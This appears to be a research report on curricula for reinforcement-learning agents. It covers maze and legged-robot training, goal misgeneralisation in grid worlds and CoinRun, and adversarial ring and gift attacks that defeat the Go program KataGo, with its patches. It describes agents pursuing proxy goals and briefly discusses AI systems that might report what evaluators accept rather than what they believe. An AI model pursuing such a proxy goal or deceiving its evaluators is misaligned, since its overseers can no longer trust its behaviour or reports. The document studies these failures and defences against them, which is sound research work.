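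Two side experiments suggest that the improvement came from the score. Replay and ACCEL both improved when the team replaced their regret estimate with learnability, and the team's own method got worse when it used a regret estimate instead. A version that treated all levels with a success rate strictly between 0 and 1 the same still beat the established curricula, but by less than learnability did. Rutherford and colleagues concluded that learnability does more than leave out levels the agent always or never solves.

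### Levels the agent never solves

A more obvious way to target weaknesses is to practise the levels the agent fails most often, scoring each level by its failure rate, $1-p$. Rutherford and colleagues found that this score worked as well as learnability for the single robot when they drew only solvable levels. It did badly when they drew from all random levels, because it favoured impossible ones.

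The random levels in the table suggest how serious this is. Their mean success rate is 69% but their learnability is close to zero, so the agent must almost always or almost never solve nearly all of them. A batch of 5,000 would contain well over 1,000 that it almost never solves. If even a tenth of those are impossible, they can fill all 100 places in the store. On solvable levels, $1-p$ is close to true regret, so its success there also suggests that regret is a sound target but the usual estimates of it are poor.

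Learnability avoids impossible levels by scoring them 0, but a solvable level that the agent has never solved also scores 0, so it gets no targeted practice until the agent happens to solve it. A level the agent solves once in 20 attempts scores only about 0.05, far less than one it solves half the time. These low scores don't matter much when difficulty rises smoothly, because progress on middling levels gradually makes the harder ones solvable, but they matter more when a rare kind of level requires a separate skill.

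Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, added a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk to the goal. In a few, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to fetch the key first. The team trained agents on random mazes and tested them on hand-designed ones that all required the key.

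Replay with either of the usual regret estimates did extremely badly on these mazes, and Sampling For Learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues attribute Sampling For Learnability's result to its learnability score, which depends only on whether an attempt succeeded, not on what happened during it. Rarely solved levels also score low, which may have contributed.

Their own score, maximised negative advantage, looks for moments when the agent's prospects got worse. Suppose an agent forecasts a score of 0.3, catches sight of the goal and raises its forecast to 0.8, then takes a wrong turn and forecasts 0.1. The drop from 0.8 to 0.1 suggests that a better policy could have gained about 0.7 more. Leaving out discounting and the rewards collected on the way, the score for a stretch of $n$ steps starting at step $t$ is

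$$\max_{0 \le k \le n} V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_{t+n}),$$

where $V(s)$ is the agent's forecast in situation $s$. The method averages this quantity over stretches of different lengths and over the whole attempt. It sets the score to zero if the agent has never solved the level, since a faulty forecast could otherwise make an impossible level look promising.

With this score, replay did better on the key mazes than any earlier method in the comparison. The score also improved replay and ACCEL on the standard hand-designed mazes. Mead and colleagues got still better results on the key mazes from a new generator that builds each maze as the agent explores it, and the generator's lead grew in larger mazes. But it takes about four times as long to train as replay or ACCEL, and the team compared methods by number of agent updates, so the result doesn't show an advantage at equal training time.

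The key mazes had new layouts, but keys, doors and blocked routes all occurred in training. The better score helped the agent learn from a rare kind of level that the generator could already make.

### Testing on the worst levels

Average results can hide these differences. In the single-robot task, every method had a similar success rate over all random solvable levels. A curriculum for weak points should show its worth on the levels where an agent does worst, so Rutherford and colleagues designed a test for them. They sampled 10,000 random solvable levels, ran the agent ten times on each, and picked out the worst $\alpha$%. If $W_\alpha$ is that set of levels, the result is the average success rate over it:

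$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|W_\alpha|}\sum_{x \in W_\alpha} p(x).$$

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure that banks use for their worst losses. With $\alpha = 1$, the test covers an agent's worst 100 levels, and with $\alpha = 100$ it gives the ordinary average. Each agent is tested on its own worst levels, so two agents' scores may come from entirely different sets.

Sampling For Learnability beat random practice, replay and ACCEL over a wide range of small values of $\alpha$. It received fewer training updates so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL. It also led on the worst levels in ordinary grid mazes, although most methods did about equally well on the usual hand-designed mazes. When the number of walls was halved, its advantage disappeared in the grid mazes but remained for the wheeled robot, for which even simple maps are hard.

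In the four-robot task, Sampling For Learnability did better than random practice and the other curricula on random and hand-designed maps. Some of the hand-designed maps had ten robots, more than any agent had met in training. But here the team gave each method the same number of updates, not the same computing time, and a Sampling For Learnability run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL on the same type of machine.

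Scoring an agent on the same attempts used to pick its worst levels underestimates its true success rate on those levels. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, simulated four attempts at each of 2,000 levels, all with a true success rate of 0.5. In those attempts, the agent's success rate on the worst quarter of levels was 0.19.

The figure is what chance would produce if each attempt were a coin toss. The agent would fail all four attempts on one level in 16, or about 125 of the 2,000, and succeed only once on another quarter, about 500. The worst 500 levels would therefore be 125 with an observed success rate of 0 and 375 with a rate of 0.25, for an average of 0.19. These levels are no harder than the others; the agent was just unlucky on them. When Gilewicz and colleagues picked the worst levels using one set of attempts and scored them on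 another, the result was 0.49, close to the true rate. Rutherford and colleagues had avoided the same error by running the agent again on the levels they had picked. A training curriculum that judges levels from a handful of attempts will also mistake some unlucky levels for weaknesses.

The worst-level test finds weak spots that a few hand-designed mazes would miss. But its 10,000 levels come from the same random generator that supplies the training levels, so it can't find weak spots on levels that generator can't produce.

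### Fourteen curricula for walking robots

Gilewicz and colleagues compared targeted and random practice for four-legged robots and tested them on terrain outside the training sample. They ran each of 14 training methods five times on each of five simulated robots, for a total of 350 runs. The robots were Wrocław University of Science and Technology's W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Every method trained the same kind of network, which received no input about the ground ahead. A run succeeded if the robot didn't fall and got far enough from its starting point.

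Eight numbers describe a terrain: the slope, the height and width of stairs, the height and wavelength of bumps, the width of gaps, and the height and size of blocks. The team could make any terrain gentler by shrinking its features towards flat ground. At difficulty 0.25, for example, a 12° slope with 4 cm stairs becomes a 3° slope with 1 cm stairs.

Earlier comparisons did not control for starting difficulty. ACCEL starts from easy levels, whereas random practice usually draws from the full range, so ACCEL could win because of its targeting or just because of its easy start. The team therefore tested three forms of random practice, none of which took into account where the robot failed. The full-range form drew terrains at full difficulty, the easy form shrank every terrain to difficulty 0.1, and the mixed form gave each terrain a random difficulty between 0 and 1.

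The other 11 methods adapted to the robot in some way:

- The terrain curriculum, a standard tool among engineers of legged robots, kept 256 random terrains for the whole run and adjusted the difficulty of each. A terrain became harder when at least half of 32 simulated robots succeeded on it, and easier when they covered less than half the distance they had been told to walk.
- Robust replay stored full-range terrains by a regret estimate. A second version used learnability, which only approximates Sampling For Learnability because it doesn't rebuild its store from a large fresh sample.
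- ACCEL started from easy terrains and edited them. One variant also enlarged the features with each edit, another did the same but scored terrains by learnability, and a third scored them by how much the robot had improved since its last visit.
- PAIRED ran in its original form and in three variants. In one, the learner also imitated the second agent, and in another the two imitated each other, to keep training stable. A third replaced the designer network with ACCEL's edits.

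All methods got the same number of simulated steps, but the replay and ACCEL methods used up to a quarter of theirs to score terrains, which left fewer for learning. Outside the PAIRED family, all methods took about the same time on a given robot, so they were compared at nearly equal compute. The PAIRED family took almost twice as long.

### Results on held-out terrain

The held-out test had seven families of terrain: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each came in four strengths, for 28 test conditions. No method trained on these families as such, but according to the published settings, about 16 of the conditions lie inside the level space, such as 4 cm stairs on otherwise flat ground. Random sampling would almost never produce them, because it varies all the features together. Another seven go beyond the training range, including 8 cm upward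 stairs when training stopped at 5 cm. The remaining five, the waves and the narrowest trenches, differ from the training terrains in shape or spacing. The suite therefore tests unusual combinations and greater strengths of familiar obstacles, but not ice, mud or moving ground.

The table shows the percentage of successful runs on the held-out terrain, with the best result for each robot in bold.

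| Training method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 52.5 | 30.2 | 20.4 | 22.3 | 9.9 |
| Random, easy | 55.4 | 38.6 | 23.8 | 28.3 | 8.0 |
| Random, mixed | 58.5 | 42.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 58.9 | **45.8** | 27.7 | 42.8 | 11.9 |
| Robust replay | 55.1 | 38.3 | 24.1 | 37.0 | 10.2 |
| Replay by learnability | 55.9 | 40.5 | 24.8 | **45.2** | 15.4 |
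| ACCEL | 57.5 | 45.1 | **33.4** | 38.3 | 17.1 |
| ACCEL, enlarging | **59.0** | 42.2 | 25.8 | 41.6 | 13.8 |
| ACCEL, enlarging, by learnability | 54.8 | 41.4 | 22.8 | 37.2 | 14.7 |
| ACCEL, by improvement | 55.3 | 40.4 | 23.0 | 30.1 | 9.0 |
| PAIRED | 50.4 | 37.3 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 14.9 |
| PAIRED, one agent imitates | 49.5 | 37.2 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| PAIRED, both imitate | 39.9 | 21.1 | 0.1 | 35.2 | **23.2** |
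| PAIRED with ACCEL's edits | 58.4 | 40.7 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 21.0 |

The targeted method, ACCEL, beat full-range random practice on all five robots, by between 5 and 16 percentage points. On average, full-range practice succeeded 27% of the time, mixed random practice 35% and ACCEL 38%. Mixed practice, which only varied the difficulty, therefore achieved about 70% of ACCEL's advantage over full-range practice.

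Targeting still seems to help. ACCEL beat mixed practice by 3 to 6 points on four of the five robots and trailed it by 1 point on W01-TEK. On Go2 and Spot, the gap was large compared with the variation between runs. The terrain curriculum clearly beat mixed practice on Go1 and Barkour and roughly matched it on the other three. Robust replay beat full-range random practice by 8 points on Go1 and 15 on Barkour. Both draw from the same full-range generator, so an easy start can't explain robust replay's gains on those two robots.

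On familiar terrain (random terrains of difficulty 0.25), the easy form of random practice beat ACCEL on Go1, Go2 and Barkour, tied with it on W01-TEK and lost only on Spot. On the held-out terrain, it did worse than ACCEL on all five robots. A study that tested only on familiar terrain would have missed this difference and might have concluded that the easy start explained all the gains. On Go1, easy practice also matched the terrain curriculum on familiar terrain, where both succeeded about 62% of the time, but it scored 39% on the held-out terrain, compared with 46% for the curriculum.

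Part of this difference may come from difficulty, since the held-out obstacles were often much larger than anything in easy practice. Even so, on Go1, Go2 and Barkour, the curriculum that scored best on familiar terrain did not score best on held-out terrain. Choosing a curriculum by its score on familiar terrain would have lowered the held-out score by between 2 and 6 points.

The terrain curriculum also shows that training on more levels does not always give better results. On Go1, full-range random practice went through about 100,000 different terrains, while the terrain curriculum adjusted the same 256 throughout. The curriculum still did far better, both on held-out terrain and on new full-range terrains, where it succeeded 19% of the time against 4% for random practice. Random practice had trained on exactly that distribution, but most of its terrains were too hard for the robot to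 learn much from.

No method was best on every robot and test set. For each robot and each of four test sets, Gilewicz and colleagues listed the best method and those not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum appeared on 13 of the 20 lists, ACCEL on 11 and full-range random practice on none. The version of PAIRED in which both agents imitate each other was best on Spot but almost never succeeded on Go2. With five runs per method and no correction for the many comparisons, some of these placements will be due to chance. The robots were still improving on Go1 and Barkour when training stopped, so longer training could change the ranking.

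Gaps in the ground stayed difficult for four of the five robots, although every generator could produce them. The team measured the widest gap each robot could cross in half its attempts, with the rest of the ground flat. W01-TEK crossed more than 5 cm under almost every method, close to the 6 cm limit of the level space, but no method got any of the other robots past 3 cm. No method trained Go2 or Spot to cross even the narrowest gap tested. Go1 also failed at that width after full-range random practice or robust replay, but it crossed about 2 cm after easy practice or the terrain curriculum. A likely reason is that the robot almost never crossed full-range gaps during training, so it had almost no successful attempts to learn from.

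## Finding rare and missing cases when a maze agent learns the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

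The reward in CoinRun was correct, but no training level separated reaching the coin from reaching the end. When the team placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often. A few levels of the right kind can therefore solve the problem if trainers know which kind to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a curriculum that ranks levels by regret can find such levels without trainers specifying the kind.

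### Levels that tell two goals apart

In the main example, a mouse in a maze earns 1 point for reaching a piece of cheese. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that heads for the corner earns almost full reward. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which means it leads to much the same behaviour in training as the true goal of reaching the cheese, but can lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

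When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the cheese is also the shortest route to the corner, so practice on these levels never favours the true goal, which is to reach the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there scores 0 if the cheese is somewhere else. The paper calls levels that separate the two goals in this way "distinguishing". This report calls them telling levels, and calls the rest ordinary levels.

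To make this precise, let $V_x(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ on level $x$ under the true goal, and $\tilde V_x(\pi)$ its score under the proxy goal. A level is ordinary if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} \tilde V_x(\pi) \;\subseteq\; \arg\max_{\pi} V_x(\pi).$$

A level is telling by a margin $C$ if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal scores more than $C$ below the best possible score on the true goal. Moving the cheese away from the corner doesn't make a level telling if walls seal the cheese off, because every policy then scores 0 and a mouse that goes to the corner does no worse than any other.

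### Average reward and worst-case regret

Training never finds a perfect policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues considered policies that score within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best, where scores run from 0 to 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of telling levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share in use.

Their theorem about average reward covers standard training on a fixed mix of levels. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and satisfies both

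$$V_{\text{train}}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{train}}(\pi') - \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{use}}(\pi) < \max_{\pi'} V_{\text{use}}(\pi') - \beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 point on each telling level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In use, it can lose more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels. For example, if 1% of training levels are telling and the mouse always goes to the corner, its average score in training is at most 0.01 below the best possible, a gap that a trainer could easily mistake for ordinary imperfection. But if every level in use is telling, the mouse may almost never get the cheese. The theorem shows only that such a policy can look nearly optimal in training. Whether training produces it depends on which policies are easy to learn.

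The companion theorem is about minimax regret, the objective that the maze curricula approximate. Let $X$ be the level space. If

$$\max_{x \in X} \text{regret}(x,\pi) \;\le\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{x \in X} \text{regret}(x,\pi') + \varepsilon,$$

then for every mix $\Lambda$ of levels from $X$,

$$V_{\Lambda}(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} V_{\Lambda}(\pi') - \varepsilon.$$

An agent that sees the whole level can, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on every mix of levels. This bound doesn't depend on the share $\alpha$. A corner-seeking mouse has regret close to 1 on some telling levels, so it fails the condition however rare those levels are. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every possible mix must be within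 $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret.

This result assumes that the teacher can find the levels where regret is high, which is the hardest part. If the teacher finds them only approximately, the bound weakens in proportion to its error.

The bound also weakens if the agent can't see the whole level. Suppose two mazes look identical from the start, one requires a left turn and the other a right turn, and there is time for only one attempt. Any policy then has regret of at least 0.5 on one of them. Once the agent's largest regret falls to 0.5, the objective doesn't reward improvement on levels where ignoring the cheese causes regret below 0.5. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes this stagnation and proposes a stricter objective to prevent it. The mouse in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments saw the entire maze, but many maze agents see only a small patch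 around them.

### Three grid worlds

The team built three worlds on a 13-by-13 grid, adapting ideas from Langosco and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of telling levels needed before agents trained by random practice pursued the true goal.

| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Telling levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese in the corner | cheese anywhere | 10% |
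| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese on the dish | cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. Collecting every key is sensible when keys are scarce, but a mouse that keeps collecting them when there are ten keys and three chests wastes time.

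The share of telling levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The team compared random practice with robust replay, which stores high-regret levels and returns to them, and with ACCEL, which also edits stored levels. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls and the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a telling one. The team ran each regret-based method with two measures of regret, one estimated and one exact. The estimated measure subtracted the agent's current average score from the best score any attempt had reached on that level. The exact measure used a program that solved each level, which is possible only in simple worlds like these.

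All the test levels came from the generator that makes levels revealing which goal an agent has learned. The agents that failed on these levels were still capable, since they did well on ordinary ones. On the test levels, they went to the corner, went to the dish or hoarded keys.

### Why a few telling levels may not be enough

A mouse can practise on levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner 1% of the time and still learn to ignore the cheese. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in a follow-up, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They trained agents in a corner world without inner walls and found that learning often went in stages. The agent first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and only later went straight to the cheese. In one run, the agent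 spent a long time in the corner-seeking stage even though the cheese was placed at random in 60% of levels. Stopping training during that stage would have left the agent with the wrong goal.

The team's theory describes a trade-off between regret and complexity. A simple policy with higher regret can win until the number of attempts $n$ reaches roughly

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\text{extra complexity of the better policy}}{\text{regret it saves}}.$$

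The regret saved is an average over training levels, so it shrinks as telling levels become rarer. Other things being equal, cutting their share from 10% to 0.1% makes the right-hand side a hundred times larger. The formula applies to an idealised learner, and nobody has proved that it holds for ordinary training. But it fits what Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw when they trained for longer. In the dish world with 0.1% telling levels, random practice gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. With fewer telling levels, 1.5 billion steps of random practice did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

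The regret-based runs took nearly twice as long as random practice, about 80 minutes against 40 in the two cheese worlds, because they made extra attempts to score levels. That extra time does not explain their advantage, at least in the dish world, where random practice did not catch up even with more than seven times as many steps.

### Turning rare levels into common ones

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when 1% of levels were telling, and some did so at lower shares, while random practice needed 10%. The curricula worked because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on telling levels, so those levels stay in the store and come up far more often than under random sampling.

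ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust combination. It largely avoided the wrong goal in all three worlds at every share of telling levels above zero, down to 0.001%. Under the published settings, a run in the corner world draws about 1.6 million random levels, so only about 16 would be telling at that share. ACCEL could make more telling levels by changing a few walls in these, but its edits never moved the cheese. The mouse can therefore have practised with the cheese in only about 16 of the 168 places outside the corner. Its success suggests that it learned something close to "go to the cheese" rather than a list of places to check.

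When the team moved the cheese around a single fixed maze, some trained agents still failed to get it in certain positions. In another experiment, the telling levels placed the cheese only in a small region near the corner, while the test placed it anywhere. Agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes succeeded in this wider test, but those trained by random practice scored poorly whatever the size of the region. Random practice can generalize to new positions when levels with unusual positions are more common in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the last fifth of each CoinRun level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

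Regret was essential to the curricula's success. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried curricula that favoured the levels with the lowest scores. In the corner world, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels these curricula stored, compared with 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. Agents trained on these curricula did badly even on ordinary levels.

### When telling levels never come up

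When none of the randomly generated levels had the cheese outside the corner, replay had no such levels to store and failed completely to find the true goal. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because when it edited a level with the cheese in the corner, the cheese stayed there.

The team then varied what the edits could do, making 12 small changes to each edited level. The table shows the effect of four editing rules in the corner world when 1% of randomly generated levels are telling. The percentages are derived from the rules and do not account for the few levels where walls seal off the cheese.

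| Editing rule | Telling level stays telling | Ordinary level becomes telling |
|---|---|---|
| Never move the cheese | 100% | 0% |
| Always reposition the cheese as the random generator would | 1% | 1% |
| Reposition it that way in about two edits out of three | 36% | 0.6% |
| Always move the cheese to a random square | 99% | 99% |

When the random supply contains no telling levels, the right-hand column falls to zero in the first three rows and stays at 99% in the last. Only the last rule filled the store with telling levels in that case, and it could still prevent the wrong goal. When telling levels were rare but present, never moving the cheese worked better than always repositioning it, because most of the repositioned copies became ordinary levels again.

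The success at zero is little evidence that targeting works. A random square is almost never the corner, so the last rule makes levels that separate going to the cheese from going to the corner, whether or not the curriculum detects the agent's weakness. Random practice also solves the corner world if its generator places the cheese at random. The outcome changed because someone allowed the curriculum to move the cheese. That person needn't suspect that the mouse has fixed on the corner. They could allow edits to everything that the level space describes, and regret could then pick out the edits that matter. In a large level space, most edits would be irrelevant, and the ranking would have to filter out far more of them than it did here.

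If no telling level ever appears, the agent's choice of goal depends on what it finds easiest to learn. In the dish world, the mouse's input normally represented the dish six times and the cheese once. When the team represented the dish only once, all methods became somewhat robust, even with very few telling levels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this kind of bias in 108 maze agents, each trained to reach one coloured shape or two in succession. They then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs. The choices were mostly consistent. Scores fitted to some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training could survive the second. But Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow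 line and found that it preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time, so colour can sometimes matter more. A developer who can't create telling levels may be able to predict which wrong goal is likely, but probably only by studying similar agents.

### When a poor estimate of regret makes things worse

The clearest failure of a regret-based method was in Keys and Chests. ACCEL did worse there than random practice when it used estimated regret, but it did well with exact regret, so the failure came from the estimate.

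The estimate subtracts the agent's average score on a level from its best, so it is too low when the agent has never done well there. Suppose a key-hoarding mouse usually opens one chest on a telling level with three chests, and has never opened more. Its average is 0.9 and its best is 1, so the estimated regret is 0.1, while the true regret is about 2.1. On an ordinary level, the mouse averages 2.5 chests and has once opened all three it had keys for, so the estimate is 0.5. The curriculum would therefore prefer the ordinary level, although the true regret on the telling one is about four times as high. Chests are scarce on telling levels, so the mouse rarely gets a high score there by luck. This error seems to have harmed ACCEL's results more than replay's because ACCEL's edits multiplied the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

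Trainers still lack a reliable substitute for exact regret, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes misestimation as a fundamental challenge. Mead and colleagues' score, which detects drops in the agent's reward forecast, might help less with a wrong goal than it did with rare key mazes. If the agent forecasts no reward from the cheese, its forecast won't fall when it walks past. Langosco and colleagues saw something like this in CoinRun, where the part of the network that forecasts reward had learned to rely on location instead of the coin.

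### The level space and the reward

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumed that trainers can build telling levels once they have identified them, so the level space must include the missing cases. The zero case meets this condition because the parameters always allowed the cheese to be elsewhere. Neither replay nor editing could reach telling levels that need an object the parameters can't describe.

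The team also assumed that the reward is correct on telling levels. That is easy to ensure with cheese but harder when people have to judge the result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that answer questions about facts their developers can't observe. An honest system reports what it believes, while another might report whatever the evaluators would accept. The two behave alike whenever the evaluators are right. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The telling cases here are those the evaluators get wrong, so if a curriculum generated them, the reward would favour the wrong answer.

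Regret can also be a poor measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a shortfall from the best possible result doesn't show whether an agent has helped or done damage. Suppose the best possible outcome is worth 100 and an agent achieves 60, for a regret of 40. If the outcome without the agent would have been worth 50, the agent has helped, but if it would have been worth 90, the agent has made things much worse. A curriculum that ranks levels by regret would rank the two cases equally. The minimax-regret theorem still limits the damage when $\varepsilon$ is small, but $\varepsilon$ is not yet small for agents with blind spots.

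Where trainers can't build levels that reveal the wrong goal, an agent could instead ask for help when it is unsure. In CHAI's *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Tu Trinh and three co-authors found that asking for help mostly works, although their methods for deciding when to ask had substantial weaknesses. The approach depends on the agent noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, and a mouse that has learned to head for the corner may not notice anything unusual when the cheese is somewhere else.

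## Patching known weaknesses in the Go program KataGo

KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program, had a gap in its training similar to that of the mouse that had rarely or never trained on levels with cheese in unusual places. It learned by playing against itself, so it practised only on positions that arose in those games. In 2022, researchers discovered a kind of position that hardly ever came up in self-play and that KataGo badly misjudged. The program's developer added such positions to its training, creating a small curriculum that targeted one known weakness. Researchers then trained new attackers against the patched program to see what the added practice had left uncovered.

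### How the ring attack works

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. When each player is trying to capture the other's group, the group with fewer liberties is usually captured first.

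KataGo's neural network suggests moves for a given board position and estimates each side's chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo plays out likely continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. It plays better with more of these search steps, which the research papers call visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, estimate that 64 search steps per move are enough to make the December 2023 version superhuman.

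Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The team blocked this trick with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, then repeated the attack. The new attacker found something quite different:

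1. The attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it.
2. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberty and captures all of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, but it doesn't detect the danger. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project site, KataGo still predicts a win with high confidence many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

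The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, and 72% when it used 10 million. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. The same attack works against other superhuman Go programs, and human experts have learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested a likely cause on a Go forum. Writing as lightvector, in *Ars Technica article about go*, he explained that the network may judge a group by starting at any stone, following the group in every direction and adding up liberties until it runs out of stones. On a large ring it never runs out, so it would count the same liberties repeatedly. If a ring has 6 liberties and the group inside it has 8, the ring will lose the race to capture, but a network that goes round twice counts 12 and judges the ring safe.

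Wu estimated that this shortcut gives the right answer for more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. Training on such games therefore does almost nothing to teach the network a better rule.

### Practice games that start from rings

Since December 2022, Wu has had KataGo start some of its practice games from ring positions. At first these games made up 0.08% of the total, and their positions were modelled on the original attacker's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring shapes that KataGo misjudged.

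Tseng and colleagues report that the practice cut the win rate of the attacker that had inspired it to 0%. They then tested the defence with fresh attackers, which researchers train or adapt against the finished model and whose attacks played no part in its training. After further training against the repaired network, the original attacker won 92% of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. The attacker's training took 8% as much compute as the network's.

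The paper doesn't state how much search KataGo used when it lost 92% of games. That rate is higher than any the paper lists for ring attacks on these networks at 4,096 search steps or more, so KataGo was probably using less search. The table shows the results at heavy search, and its last column compares the attacker's total training compute with the network's.

| KataGo network | Ring attacker | Search steps a move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's compute |
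|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring practice | original | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no ring practice | original | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | adapted | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | adapted again | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | adapted again | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | large ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu patched KataGo again by adding positions from the attacker that had beaten the December network. By May, that attacker's win rate at 4,096 search steps had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then adapted another attacker, which built bigger, oblong rings and won 75% of games against the patched network.

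Wu's patch closed a narrow weakness but left open a wider one, the large ring, which existed before the patch and was easier to exploit. The large-ring attacker had never trained against the December network, but at 65,536 search steps it beat that network in 35% of games, compared with 27% for the attacker trained to beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, also reproduced both attacks by hand against the December network. The earlier attack took him more than 20 attempts at 512 search steps, while the large ring worked on his third attempt, at 4,096 steps.

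The compute comparison sets the attacker against all of KataGo's training, nearly all of which was ordinary self-play. By the paper's estimates, the May 2024 network took about 41,500 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), about 18,400 of them after ring practice began. If a few tenths of a percent of the games started from rings, those games probably used fewer than 100 GPU-days. Adapting the large-ring attacker took 293, on top of almost 3,400 for the earlier attackers it was developed from. The attack used much less compute than building KataGo, but several times as much as the practice meant to prevent it.

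### An attack with no ring

To look for other kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues started one attacker from an early version that hadn't yet discovered rings. It learned to make KataGo give up two stones needlessly. A player normally makes this sacrifice to capture one stone back, but the attacker sets up the board so that the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. As a result, a group of the attacker's stones that had been effectively dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

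The gift attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 search steps, with 6% of the network's compute. More search protected KataGo much better against this attack than against rings, and the attack's win rate fell steeply above about 1,000 steps. Pelrine could reproduce the attack when KataGo took only one search step, but failed at 256 and 512. He suspects it works only when KataGo searches the area enough to rate taking the gift highly, but not enough to discover what follows.

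Ring practice probably didn't cause this flaw. When the team told Wu about it, he checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions. The attacker may have failed to beat the older networks because it had specialised in steering one particular network into those positions. If so, ring practice left a weakness it didn't target roughly unchanged.

After the gift weakness was identified, Wu added gift positions to KataGo's training in the same February 2024 patch, and the attacker then won none of 200 games against the May network. The team didn't train a new gift attacker against that network, so it's unknown whether training on gift positions transfers to variants any better than training on ring positions does.

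### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's ring practice relied on hand-picked positions and took up very little of KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, starting from the June 2022 network and the original ring attacker. Each round had two stages:

1. The defender trained until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.
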